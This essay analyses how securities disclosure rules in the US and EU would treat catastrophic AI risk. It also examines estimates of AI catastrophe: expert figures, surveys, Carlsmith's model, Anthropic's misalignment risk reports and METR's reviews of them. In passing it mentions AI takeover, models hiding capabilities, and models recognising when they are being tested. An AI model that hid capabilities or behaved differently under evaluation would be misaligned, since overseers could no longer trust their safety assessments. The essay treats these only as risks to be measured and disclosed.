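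Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation strengthens this argument. Its investors buy a share in a company meant to benefit humanity over the long term, and extinction would be the complete failure of that purpose. Amodei's listing-day message, which Hindustan Times quoted, named the possible loss of control over increasingly powerful systems among his concerns. An investor who accepts lower returns for the sake of the mission would want to know how likely the company's managers think extinction is. The argument is untested, though, and the leading materiality cases were all about money.

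### People who own the whole market

A different reply concerns investors who care only about money but own shares in many companies. Suppose someone has $100,000 in an index fund, of which $1,000 is in Anthropic. Releasing a model early would raise Anthropic's expected value by 10%, but it would also add 0.5 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe that cuts the value of the other holdings by 40%. In expectation, the investor would gain $100 on Anthropic and lose $198 on everything else, so they would oppose the early release, though someone who owned only Anthropic would want it.

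If the catastrophe were extinction, the expected loss would be about $500, or half a percent of the whole portfolio. Because every asset would have the same payoff after extinction, the chance of it gives an investor no reason to prefer one asset over another when the investor's choice doesn't affect the risk. But a vote on the release could change the risk. The chance of extinction could therefore matter a great deal to how investors vote their shares, even if it is irrelevant to which shares they choose.

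John Coffee, a securities-law scholar at Columbia, argued in 2021 that diversified investors care mainly about systematic risk, which affects the whole market and which they cannot escape by spreading their money. He said this helps explain why large institutions press companies to disclose more about environmental and social matters. Many of Anthropic's owners may soon be diversified investors, since The Tech Portal reported that the shares could become eligible for the Nasdaq-100 index after 15 trading days. Funds that track the index would then have to buy them.

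The main objection is that company law deals with one company at a time. In 2024 Delaware's Court of Chancery dismissed a suit by James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder who argued that the directors should consider the harm Meta did to its shareholders' other investments. The court held that directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that particular company. The case was about directors' duties, not disclosure, but it is consistent with the materiality decisions, which also concern the company's own securities. Better disclosure would also change few of an index fund's decisions about its Anthropic shares, because the fund can't sell them over this risk and can't outvote the co-founders.

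### What the buyers did

Buyers were not deterred. Anthropic increased its offering from 825 million shares to 980 million and still sold them above its price range, at $83. Investors ordered nearly seven times the shares available, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion to top SpaceX’s record debut*, which cited Bloomberg. Financial Express' *Anthropic’s blockbuster IPO* mentioned reports of almost $500 billion in orders, which Anthropic has not confirmed. The shares closed their first day at $97.17, up 17%, while the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq both fell by more than 2%, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*.

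These investors did not necessarily think extinction was unlikely. An investor who put the chance at 10% could rank Anthropic's shares and bonds in the same order as one who put it at zero, so both might have bought the shares.

Even the risk of a survivable catastrophe may not deter a buyer who expects large gains. The Tech Portal reported early analyst views ranging from a fair value of $92 at Morningstar to a two-year target of $155 at Melius Research. Suppose neither figure accounts for catastrophe, and two buyers each think there is a 25% chance that one makes the shares worthless. Ignoring interest, a buyer who trusts Melius would value the shares at about $116 and buy at $83, while a buyer who trusts Morningstar would value them at $69 and not buy. Because buyers who see the same risk can make different decisions, an outsider who sees only their orders cannot tell how likely they thought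 a catastrophe was.

The number of orders is also a poor measure of conviction. Bankers had told investors that existing backers would get priority, and investors who expect to receive only part of their order have a reason to ask for more. Hindustan Times reported that some investors were offering parts of their allocations to others, collecting fees and reducing their own risk before trading began. Others may have planned to sell to index funds within weeks. If the annual chance of extinction is 1%, someone who holds the shares for three weeks faces a risk of about 0.06%, which is negligible compared with the usual price movements of a newly listed share. Anyone who found the danger intolerable could decline to place an order, and there were enough other bids for the offering to sell without them.

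## Where the risk belongs in a company's filings

US securities law requires companies to disclose particular kinds of information in particular places in their filings, and each place has its own test. There is no general rule that a company must tell investors everything material, so a company that considers a risk material still has to work out where, if anywhere, it belongs.

The AI developer from the earlier example is worth $1.5 trillion and would lose $300 billion if criminals used its model for a large attack on banks and hospitals. Suppose everyone now accepts the security team's estimate of a 1% chance of this each year.

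### When a company may stay silent

The main authority on liability for silence is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024). A Macquarie subsidiary stored No. 6 fuel oil, which typically contains close to 3% sulfur. In 2016 a United Nations agency adopted a rule limiting the sulfur in shipping fuel to 0.5% by 2020, and Macquarie did not discuss the rule in its offering documents. In February 2018 Macquarie announced that customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the market for that oil was declining, and its shares fell 41%. Moab Partners sued under Rule 10b-5, arguing that SEC rules had required Macquarie to disclose the effect of the sulfur limit.

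The Court unanimously held that a breach of the SEC's disclosure rules was not enough on its own to support Moab's claim. The part of Rule 10b-5 that Moab relied on covers false statements and half-truths (statements that are accurate as far as they go but leave out critical qualifying information). It does not cover "pure omissions", in which a company says nothing and the circumstances give its silence no special meaning.

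If an AI developer's annual report doesn't mention misuse, investors who lose money after an attack can't sue under that part of the rule merely because the report was silent. But if the report says that the developer tests every model for dangerous capabilities, and omits that one model broke into a replica of a bank's network during those tests, investors could argue that the statement is a half-truth. The outcome would be hard to predict because, according to Kramer Levin's *Supreme Court Resolves Circuit Split and Holds Pure Omissions Outside Reach of Section 10(b) Liability*, the Court declined to explain when a half-truth is misleading or what counts as a "statement made". The decision probably protects AI developers less than most companies, because developers publish so much about safety that a missing fact will often qualify something they have already said.

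The rule for a prospectus is stricter because, as the Court pointed out, Section 11 also covers the omission of required facts. If the developer leaves out a fact that the SEC's form requires, investors can sue even if the omission doesn't make another statement misleading. If it leaves the same fact out of next year's annual report, shareholders generally can't sue unless the omission makes another statement misleading or the developer incorporates that report into a later registration statement.

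The SEC can enforce its requirements in both documents. *Trend Disclosure Under S-K 303* (Silverman and Bell, 2017) describes a case in which the former chief executive and chief financial officer of UTi Worldwide each agreed to pay $40,000 after the SEC found that they had caused the company to leave a known trend or uncertainty out of its reports. Penalties of that size would hardly worry the managers of a $1.5 trillion company, so the threat of shareholder suits over the prospectus probably matters more.

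None of the required items is about AI disasters. *The LLM Public Offering*, a March 2026 law-journal blog post by Jia, notes that current SEC disclosure requirements do not specifically address modern AI risks. The developer therefore has to describe the attack under items that the SEC wrote for all companies.

### Risk factors

The most natural place to disclose these risks is the risk-factor section. Item 105 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rulebook for the parts of a filing outside the financial statements, requires a company to discuss there the material factors that make an investment in it "speculative or risky" (FindLaw, *(Item 105) Risk factors*). Item 105 sets no minimum probability, so the only threshold is materiality, which for a contingent event means the probability-magnitude test.

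If the chance of an attack is 1% a year, an investor who holds the developer's shares for ten years has about a 10% chance of losing a fifth of their value in an attack. No court has ruled on a risk like this, but a reasonable investor would probably want to know about it. Adding a risk factor takes the developer little effort, and its lawyers would almost certainly advise it.

Companies might have had more room to leave out the risk of an unlikely attack before November 2020, when the current version of the SEC's risk-factor rule took effect (Mayer Brown, 2021). The SEC changed the rule to require discussion of material factors instead of the "most significant" ones. Under the old wording, a company with 200 risks could plausibly have argued that an unlikely attack wasn't among the most significant, even if investors would have wanted to know about it.

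Item 105 discourages companies from listing risks that could apply to any company. Any that a company includes must go at the end of the section, under the heading "General Risk Factors". A warning that criminals may use AI to attack the developer's own computers belongs there, because every company with computers faces the same danger. The risk that criminals may use the developer's model to attack its customers is specific to the developer, so it belongs in the main part of the section, under a subheading that adequately describes it.

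If the risk factors section is longer than 15 pages, the company must also summarise the principal risks in a bulleted or numbered list of no more than two pages near the front. A developer with 93 pages of risk factors, as Anthropic had, can therefore include only a small fraction of them in the summary. The SEC prescribes no method for choosing them, so a reader can treat the selection as some evidence of what management considers most important. *Statement on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), from the U.S. Impact Investing Alliance, calls the results of the summary requirement mixed because many companies added a summary without shortening the rest.

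Item 105 requires a company to explain concisely how each risk affects it, but doesn't require it to say how likely each risk is or to rank them. The developer could comply fully by describing the attack in a clear paragraph, and its investors still wouldn't know whether the chance was 0.1% or 10%.

### Management's discussion of known trends

A prospectus or annual report also contains management's discussion and analysis (MD&A), in which managers explain the company's results and finances. Item 303 of Regulation S-K, reproduced in Deloitte's *Subpart 229.300 — Financial Information*, requires them to describe known trends or uncertainties that have had, or are “reasonably likely” to have, a material effect on sales or income. They must also describe anything known that is reasonably likely to change the company's liquidity, meaning its ability to meet its cash needs.

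The SEC has twice declined to use the probability-magnitude test for Item 303. In a footnote to its guidance on the item, *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* (1989), the SEC called the test “inapposite”, a year after the Supreme Court had approved it in Basic. When the SEC revised Item 303 in November 2020, a commenter asked it to adopt the test. The SEC refused and gave its reasons in *Management's Discussion and Analysis, Selected Financial Data, and Supplementary Financial Information* (2021). It agreed with other commenters that the test could bring in matters “large in potential magnitude but low in probability”. It also noted that the Court had developed the test for mergers, whose probability, timing and effects may be easy to estimate.

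An AI-enabled attack is the kind of event the SEC wanted to keep out. The SEC kept the Court's definition of "material" and rejected only the idea that a large enough loss can make up for a very low probability.

The 1989 guidance has two steps. Managers first judge whether a known event or uncertainty is likely to happen. If they decide it isn't reasonably likely, they don't have to disclose it. If they can't decide, they must assume it will happen and disclose it unless they conclude that a material effect isn't reasonably likely. The developer's managers, who put the attack at 1% a year, would stop at the first step without considering the $300 billion.

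The revised guidance makes some other cases less clear. The SEC says managers need not disclose remote events, but should disclose a known event that is "not remote" if it would have a material effect and a reasonable investor would consider its omission important. The outside expert's estimate of 10% a year falls between "remote" and "likely". The SEC also declined to set a percentage or a time frame, so managers who look only a year ahead can leave out a risk that would be hard to call remote over a decade.

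Managers who cannot assess a risk's likelihood may have to disclose more than managers who consider it remote. Suppose the developer's managers tell the board that nobody can say how likely the attack is. They can no longer stop at the first step, so they have to assume that the attack will happen. A $300 billion loss is plainly material, and they would probably have to discuss it in MD&A if it counts as a known uncertainty. The managers don't need an exact figure to avoid this result. If they have good reason to think that the chance is between 0.1% and 1%, they can call it remote without narrowing that range. The SEC requires that judgment to be objectively reasonable when they make it.

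The attack may also not count as "known". The 1989 guidance requires managers to discuss present trends and uncertainties, but lets them choose whether to anticipate future events. An attack that nobody has attempted looks more like a future event, though the danger may already be affecting the business. The guidance lists changes in insurance coverage among the things a company must disclose when it reasonably expects a material effect. In another example, a company told investors that a new law might require it to spend about $30 million on safety equipment, although officials had only proposed the detailed regulations.

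If insurers have told the developer that they will stop covering misuse next year, it may have to discuss that in MD&A even though the chance of an attack is still 1%. It may also have to discuss lost sales. Suppose there is a 60% chance that worried banks will cancel $4 billion of orders next year. If $4 billion is material to the developer's sales, MD&A has to cover the cancellations because they are likely, even though the expected loss of $2.4 billion is less than the $3 billion expected annual loss from the attack.

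### Losses in the accounts

The financial statements have the narrowest test. The relevant US standard, ASC 450-20 from the Financial Accounting Standards Board, covers loss contingencies, which are possible losses from something that has already happened and whose outcome is still uncertain. General business risks don't qualify, and neither do future attacks. Even if the developer were 99% sure that criminals would attack next year, it could not deduct the expected loss from this year's profit.

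Now suppose that the attack happens in November and the developer's financial year ends in December. Of the $300 billion loss, only the $120 billion in legal claims can be a loss contingency, because the rest consists of sales the company has not yet made and regulatory costs it has not yet incurred. What it must do about the claims depends on how likely it is to have to pay:

- If a loss is "probable", meaning likely, and the company can reasonably estimate the amount, it records the loss immediately. If its lawyers can say only that the bill will be between $40 billion and $120 billion, and no figure in that range is a better estimate than the others, it records $40 billion and discloses the possible further loss.
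- If a loss is "reasonably possible", meaning more than remote but less than likely, the company describes it in a note to the accounts. The note must give an estimate or a range, or state that the company cannot make one.
- If the chance of a loss is "remote", meaning slight, the company usually doesn't have to disclose anything.

The standard does not define these words as percentages. A company that records a loss may also have to explain in MD&A why the figure is uncertain and how much it depends on the assumptions behind it, if that information is material and reasonably available.

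Whether a company should mention a claim in a note to its financial statements depends on the chance of losing money on the claim, not on the chance of a catastrophe. In the advocacy groups' lawsuit against Anthropic and other developers, for example, each company has to judge how likely it is to lose. Its managers could believe that AI has a 25% chance of destroying humanity and still consider the lawsuit too weak to mention.

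A stricter condition applies when nobody has yet brought a claim and the potential claimants have shown no sign of knowing that they have one. The company must then disclose the claim only if they will probably bring it and there is a reasonable possibility that the company will lose. Suppose the developer finds from its own records that the attackers used its model, but none of the hospitals knows this. If the managers put the chance of a claim at 30%, they can leave it out of the notes, however large it would be. They would still have to check the risk factors, because a passage that described such an attack only as a possibility might now be misleading.

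### Updates after the offering

After listing, a company updates its risk factors in Part II, Item 1A of its quarterly report on Form 10-Q, as Mayer Brown explains. The update covers only material changes since the annual report, and the quarterly MD&A also concentrates on what has changed.

Suppose new tests lead the security team to raise its estimate of the chance of an attack from 1% to 3% a year. The expected annual loss rises from $3 billion to $9 billion, and the chance of an attack within ten years rises from 10% to 26%. The developer would have a good reason to revise its risk factor in the next quarterly report, particularly if the old wording described the danger as very small. It could still reasonably leave the attack out of MD&A, because most people would not call 3% a year likely.

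Between those reports, a company files a current report on Form 8-K, generally within four business days of an event listed on the form. A change in a risk estimate isn't on the list. The form covers material cybersecurity incidents, but only those that endanger the company's own systems or the information on them. The theft of an AI developer's model could qualify, but criminals' use of the model to attack a hospital probably wouldn't, though the developer could report it voluntarily.

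Companies may also report less often, since the SEC has proposed semi-annual reporting (National Law Review, *A Preview of SEC Fall Rulemaking for Public Companies*). A&O Shearman expects final versions of some significant disclosure proposals in early 2027 (*The SEC's Public Company Agenda*, 2026).

### The thresholds compared

The table applies each test to the $300 billion attack while its probability is still 1% a year and it has not happened.

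| Place | Test | Does the attack belong there? | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk factors (Item 105) | Material factor that makes the shares risky | Probably | A much lower probability or a much smaller loss |
| MD&A (Item 303) | Known, and reasonably likely to have a material effect | Probably not | The attack becomes likely, managers cannot assess its likelihood, or its effects on sales, insurance or spending become known |
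| Note to the accounts (ASC 450-20) | Something has happened, and a loss is at least reasonably possible | No | An attack occurs, and victims bring claims that could succeed or will probably do so |
| Loss recorded in the accounts (ASC 450-20) | Something has happened, the loss is probable, and the company can estimate it | No | The company will probably have to pay, and can estimate how much |
| Quarterly report (Form 10-Q) | Material change since the annual report | No, if nothing has changed | New tests or misuse substantially raise the estimate |
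| Current report (Form 8-K) | Event on the form's list | No | A listed event occurs, such as a material breach of the developer's own systems |

An investor who finds the attack only in the risk factors can't conclude that managers think it unimportant. Managers may consider it the greatest danger the company faces and still have no reason to mention it in MD&A or the accounts. If it does appear in one of those places, the investor learns that managers have either decided the danger is more than remote, found that they can't assess it, or seen it begin to affect the business.

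### The European approach

A company that offers shares to the public in the European Union, or lists them on a regulated market there, generally has to follow the EU Prospectus Regulation. Article 16, which the EU amended in 2024, requires the company to assess the materiality of each risk factor by its probability and the expected size of its negative impact. This test is close to the balance in Basic, but the company must apply it when writing the prospectus, whereas American courts mostly apply theirs afterwards, when investors sue. The company must group its risks into a limited number of categories and put the most material ones first in each. It may also publish its assessment on a scale of low, medium and high.

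The main change for the AI developer would be the ranking. Suppose one category contains both the attack and a 30% annual chance of losing $10 billion in copyright lawsuits. Using the security team's estimate for the attack, both risks have an expected loss of $3 billion a year. Article 16 has no formula for combining probability and magnitude, so the developer could defend putting either first. But if its managers believe the outside expert, whose estimate implies an expected loss of $30 billion a year from the attack, they would struggle to justify putting it second. The managers would have to settle their disagreement at least well enough to choose an order. Investors who saw the attack listed above the lawsuits would learn something about its estimated importance, even without a number.

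The developer could weaken this effect by putting catastrophic misuse in a category of its own. The attack would then automatically come first in that category, and investors would learn nothing about how it compared with the lawsuits.

The scale would be of limited help because it is optional and rates materiality as a whole, not probability. A company could give the same "high" rating to a 1% chance of losing $300 billion and a 60% chance of losing $5 billion. A reader who saw only the rating couldn't tell whether the loss was likely, or unlikely but very large.

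The EU is stricter than the SEC about generic warnings. The SEC's Item 105 allows a company to include them at the end of the risk factors section, but the EU's Article 16 prohibits risk factors that are generic or serve only as disclaimers. An AI developer's warning that AI might one day endanger humanity could violate Article 16, because it would be equally true in a bank's prospectus. To keep the warning, the developer would have to explain how its own models could contribute to the danger, or how the danger would affect its business in particular.

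## Obtaining an estimate and judging what it is worth

All of these American and European tests require a company to judge, at least roughly, how likely a disaster is. The hypothetical AI developer's managers have three estimates of the attack's annual probability, 0.1%, 1% and 10%, and need to know how each adviser arrived at a number and how far to trust it. The same questions apply to the larger set of published estimates of AI disasters, which come from individuals' judgements, surveys, forecasting tournaments, models that multiply the probabilities of the steps in a scenario, and developers' own risk reports.

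### Personal judgements

The best-known estimates come from individuals who weigh the arguments and settle on a number, usually without a calculation that others could repeat. Amodei's 10% to 25% is one example. Nolan applied it to the destruction of humanity, but in a 2023 podcast interview Amodei gave it as the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation, which could still leave billions of people alive. He included misuse by people and governments as well as failures of the AI itself.

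Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), was more specific. According to Gold's *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026), he put the chance that AI kills all humans in the next decade at more than 10% in September 2026. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) reported this as the probability that AI "could kill humans". Taken literally, that claim is much weaker, because a single death would make it true. A company that wants to rely on somebody's estimate should therefore check that person's own words.

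An expert's stated estimate may already allow for other people's views. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the most cited AI researchers, as saying that 10% within 20 years would be a reasonable figure to give governments, and as saying in April 2024 that he actually thought the existential threat was above 50%. Hinton has explained that he lowers his own estimate to allow for colleagues who are less worried. Both figures are honest, but a company that averaged his 10% with his colleagues' estimates would count the colleagues' views twice.

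Other people give a probability only under stated conditions. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can. Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, hopes they will do better. According to thezvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, he also sees a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nothing slows down. This second estimate is about what AI will be able to do, not whether it would overthrow anyone.

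### Surveys and tournaments

A survey collects many people's judgements instead of relying on one person's. The largest survey of AI researchers known to Henry (*Whatever the Odds*, 2026) is from 2023, when Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Depending on the wording of the question, 38% to 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. Critics thought the framing encouraged alarm, and only about 15% of the invited researchers took part.

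The answers also depended heavily on the question. Researchers asked about AI causing human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, gave a median of 5%. Others were asked only about these outcomes happening because humans could not control the AI, and gave a median of 10%. The narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one, so at least part of the difference must come from the wording or from who happened to answer.

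Forecasting tournaments use more exact questions and reward people for good answers. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting political and economic events. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cut the human population below 5,000 by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For AI killing at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 12% and about 2%.

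Neither group is clearly more trustworthy. The experts know more about AI, but people who already fear it may be more likely to study its dangers. The superforecasters have a record of accurate forecasts, but on questions that resolved within months or a few years.

### Multiplying the steps of a scenario

To build a quantified risk model, analysts break a disaster into steps, estimate the chance of each step given that the earlier ones have happened, and multiply those chances together. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did this in 2021 for existential catastrophe from AI systems that seek power. He estimated a 65% chance that developers could build sufficiently capable systems by 2070, and an 80% chance that they would have strong reasons to do so. He gave a 40% chance that safe systems would be much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones, and a 65% chance that some of the unsafe systems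 would seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage. Finally, he gave a 40% chance that this would grow into a permanent loss of human control, and a 95% chance that such a loss would be an existential catastrophe. Multiplying these estimates gives a chance of about 5% for the whole sequence.

Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Reviewers who put their own numbers into his six steps got results from far below 0.001% to more than 75%. Such a spread arises easily because modest differences at each step compound. Raising the probability of each of six steps from 60% to 80%, for example, raises the result from about 5% to about 26%.

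The method is still useful because it shows where people disagree. Suppose the AI developer's three advisers break their estimates into the same four steps:

| Step, in a given year | Product team | Security team | Outside expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals try to use the model for a large attack | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| They get past its safeguards | 2% | 20% | 100% |
| The attack succeeds | 20% | 20% | 20% |
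| The developer loses about $300 billion | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| **All four** | **0.1%** | **1%** | **10%** |

The advisers agree about the last two steps and nearly agree about the first. Almost all of their disagreement is about the safeguards, which the developer can test.

The main technical danger is treating steps as independent when they are not. If two safeguards each fail 10% of the time for unrelated reasons, both will fail 1% of the time. But if the same trick defeats both, that figure rises to 10%, and an estimate that assumes independence would be ten times too low.

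### Verbal ratings in risk reports

Developers' risk reports, which some AI safety laws now require, often give the estimated risk as a word. The main example is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August and covering the period to 15 July. It rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend) in high-stakes settings. Anthropic raised this rating from "very low" in February to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

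Anthropic supports the rating with eight claims, each with its own evidence. One is that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong capabilities. Another is that they are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has failed to notice. Others concern whether Anthropic's safeguards would limit the damage. The structure resembles a quantified model, but the probabilities are phrases such as "somewhat unlikely", which a reader cannot multiply.

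The seventh claim, that Anthropic has considered enough kinds of threat, matters more than its place in the list suggests. If it is false, the rating could be wrong even if all the other claims are true.

### Comparing the questions

Many apparent contradictions between these estimates disappear once the questions are side by side.

| Estimate | Cause | Harm | Time span | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
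| Amodei: 10–25% | Any AI, including misuse | Catastrophe on the scale of civilisation | None given | None given |
| Hubinger: over 10% | Any AI | Death of all humans | Ten years | None given |
| Hinton: 10% | Any AI | End of humanity | 20 years | None given |
| Christiano: about 50% | Any AI | AI takeover | None given | Developers build as fast and as easily as they can |
| Survey: 38–51% of researchers say at least 10% | Advanced AI | As bad as extinction | Varies with the question | None given |
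| Tournament: experts 3%, superforecasters 0.38% | Any AI | Fewer than 5,000 survivors | To 2100 | None given |
| Carlsmith: about 5% | AI that seeks power | Permanent loss of human control | To 2070 | None given |
| Anthropic: "low" | Misalignment in Anthropic's own models | Catastrophic harm | Models up to 15 July 2026 | Anthropic's safeguards operate |

Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25% can be consistent with his company's rating of "low" because his estimate covers every developer's AI and also future systems. Suppose he thinks today's models have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe and everything built later has a 15% chance. He could then give an estimate in that range and still approve a report that rates the current risk as "low".

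The same goes for Hubinger. He was one of two internal reviewers of an earlier report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which concluded that the risk from misaligned models then in use was “very low, but not fully negligible”. Reviewing the report does not mean that he agreed with it, but if he did, that would not contradict his later estimate.

Low risks also add up. If developers release a new generation of models every six months and each generation has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years is 18%. An honest company could rate the risk as "low" twenty times in a row while its chief executive put the overall risk in the middle of Amodei's range. A 10% chance within a decade implies an average risk of about 0.5% per half-year across all developers. Someone who believes the 10% figure but thinks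 today's risk is far lower must expect the risk to rise, and a company could reasonably ask them what would cause the rise and when.

"Catastrophic harm," however, includes disasters much smaller than extinction, so any given model is at least as likely to cause catastrophic harm as extinction. A narrower definition of harm therefore cannot explain Anthropic's "low."

The experts and superforecasters differed about eightfold even when they answered the same question about extinction. Bensinger and colleagues, presenting the view of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expect extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, while Carlsmith's more sceptical reviewers considered a far smaller probability of catastrophe realistic.

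For some decisions this does not matter. Henry reports that Christiano told an audience in Toronto that, whether the probability was 5%, 50% or 90%, the danger was plausible enough to prepare for. A disaster that would ruin the company could well be material at any of those probabilities too. But the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% by 2100 is roughly 0.005% a year, and a company could defend treating a risk that small as immaterial if only money counts.

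### Why nobody can check the headline numbers

Weather forecasters can check whether it rains on about 10% of the days they gave a 10% chance of rain. Nobody can check estimates of human extinction this way, because it has never happened. Gold objects that an exact figure from the head of alignment science at Anthropic sounds like an expert's measurement, although no field has a track record of predicting such events.

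Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens helps very little in estimating its probability. Suppose someone thinks the chance of extinction is equally likely to be 10% or 1% a decade. If humanity survives the next ten years, they should still give the higher figure a 48% probability. The probability of a smaller disaster is somewhat easier to estimate this way. If the AI developer's managers initially think the chance of the attack is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10% a year, ten years without one should reduce their confidence in the higher figure to 26%, but they have to write the prospectus now.

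Testing the models is faster. If a model behaves well in 1,000 randomly chosen tests, a standard rule of thumb puts its failure rate below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, but this estimate holds only if the model behaves the same way outside the tests. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that models' possible awareness of being in a test creates “a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety”, as The Straits Times reported. More tests of the same kind would not remove that limitation, because a model that recognises the first tests may recognise the added ones too.

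The developer holds much of the other evidence. Only Anthropic can see how its staff use unreleased models or how often its monitoring catches bad behaviour, and it has commercial reasons to keep some of this secret. Outsiders mostly have to trust its choice of what to publish.

Debate hasn't settled the disagreement either. Participants in the 2022 tournament spent months exchanging arguments, with prizes for persuading others, and the two groups' estimates hardly converged. The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks of discussion. The worried group's median for extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, and they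 disagreed mainly about what would follow.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

Outside review is the usual remedy when a company holds most of the evidence. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report about automated research and development (R&D). Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating R&D in any field was very low. METR judged that the report did not adequately support that conclusion.

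METR objected mainly to a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the models. It thought the results were of little use for judging the overall risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". It had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely, which could also be dangerous.

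METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had had only Anthropic's original evidence. Readers told only that an independent reviewer had confirmed the rating would not know that the reviewer had rejected the argument for it.

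METR wrote two reviews of the August report. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. In a heading, thezvi summarised METR's position as questioning the methodology while affirming that the risk was low.

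METR had much better access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An investor would want to know both findings, which are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low.

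The same day, METR published a broader study. Four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Readers cannot fully check this conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

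CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that since October, six METR employees have had access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk staff, and that METR can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the companies they evaluate. But Mother Jones points out that companies still decide who gets access. METR's agreement is better evidence than Anthropic's rating alone, but weaker than an audit the company could not refuse.

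### The reactor safety study of 1975

The nuclear industry faced a similar problem fifty years ago, when it had to estimate the chance of accidents that had never happened. In 1972, the US Atomic Energy Commission began a study to help Congress decide whether to extend the Price-Anderson Act, which limits the industry's liability for accidents. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the study. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over regulating reactors, released the final version in October 1975 as the Reactor Safety Study, or WASH-1400.

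Rasmussen's team could not estimate the probability of a meltdown by counting past ones, so they calculated it from the probabilities of smaller failures. They began with an event such as a burst pipe and drew an event tree, with a branch for each safety system working or failing. For each system they drew a fault tree, which traces a failure back to the pumps, valves, switches and human mistakes that could cause it. Engineers had data on many of those parts. The team then multiplied the probabilities along the branches to get the probability of each kind of accident.

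The results looked reassuring. The NRC's press release put the chance of a reactor accident killing a person living near a plant at one in five billion a year. It also discussed an accident with a probability of one in a million per reactor per year. With 60 reactors running, such an accident would happen about once in 17,000 years, so experience could not confirm the figure. *NRC withdraws rassmussen summary endorsement* (1979) reports that the executive summary, written for a general audience, became the best-known part of the study, and that people quoted it extensively to show that reactors were extremely safe.

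Critics soon challenged it, including the Union of Concerned Scientists in *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977). Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee on interior affairs, wrote to the NRC about his misgivings, especially over the summary. In July 1977 the NRC set up a review group of seven scientists and engineers under Harold Lewis, a physics professor at the University of California, Santa Barbara.

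The group reported in September 1978 that it could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but believed the error ranges around them were greatly understated. The data were often inadequate, some of the statistics were questionable, and the study's team had been unable to quantify common-cause failures, in which one event disables several safety systems at once. The group also found that the study's team had ignored or evaded some sound criticism, and that the study was so unclear that reviewers struggled to follow its reasoning. The group called the executive summary “a poor description of the contents of the report” because the summary understated both the possible consequences of an accident and the uncertainty about its likelihood.

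The NRC accepted these findings on 18 January 1979. Hendrie (1979), who chaired the NRC, wrote to three congressional chairmen and enclosed a policy statement that withdrew any past endorsement of the executive summary. The NRC also stopped treating the study's estimate of the overall risk of an accident as reliable. But it did not abandon the study as a whole, and it supported wider use of the method where the data were good enough. Its staff could use the method to compare reactor designs or find the weakest part of a plant, but they could not use the study's probabilities as the main basis for a regulatory decision. The NRC would include the Lewis report with every copy of the study it sent out.

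Lewis defended the same distinction on television, in *Nuclear Reactors* on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report. His group wanted the NRC to use the method much more widely, to focus its research and regulation on the real weaknesses.

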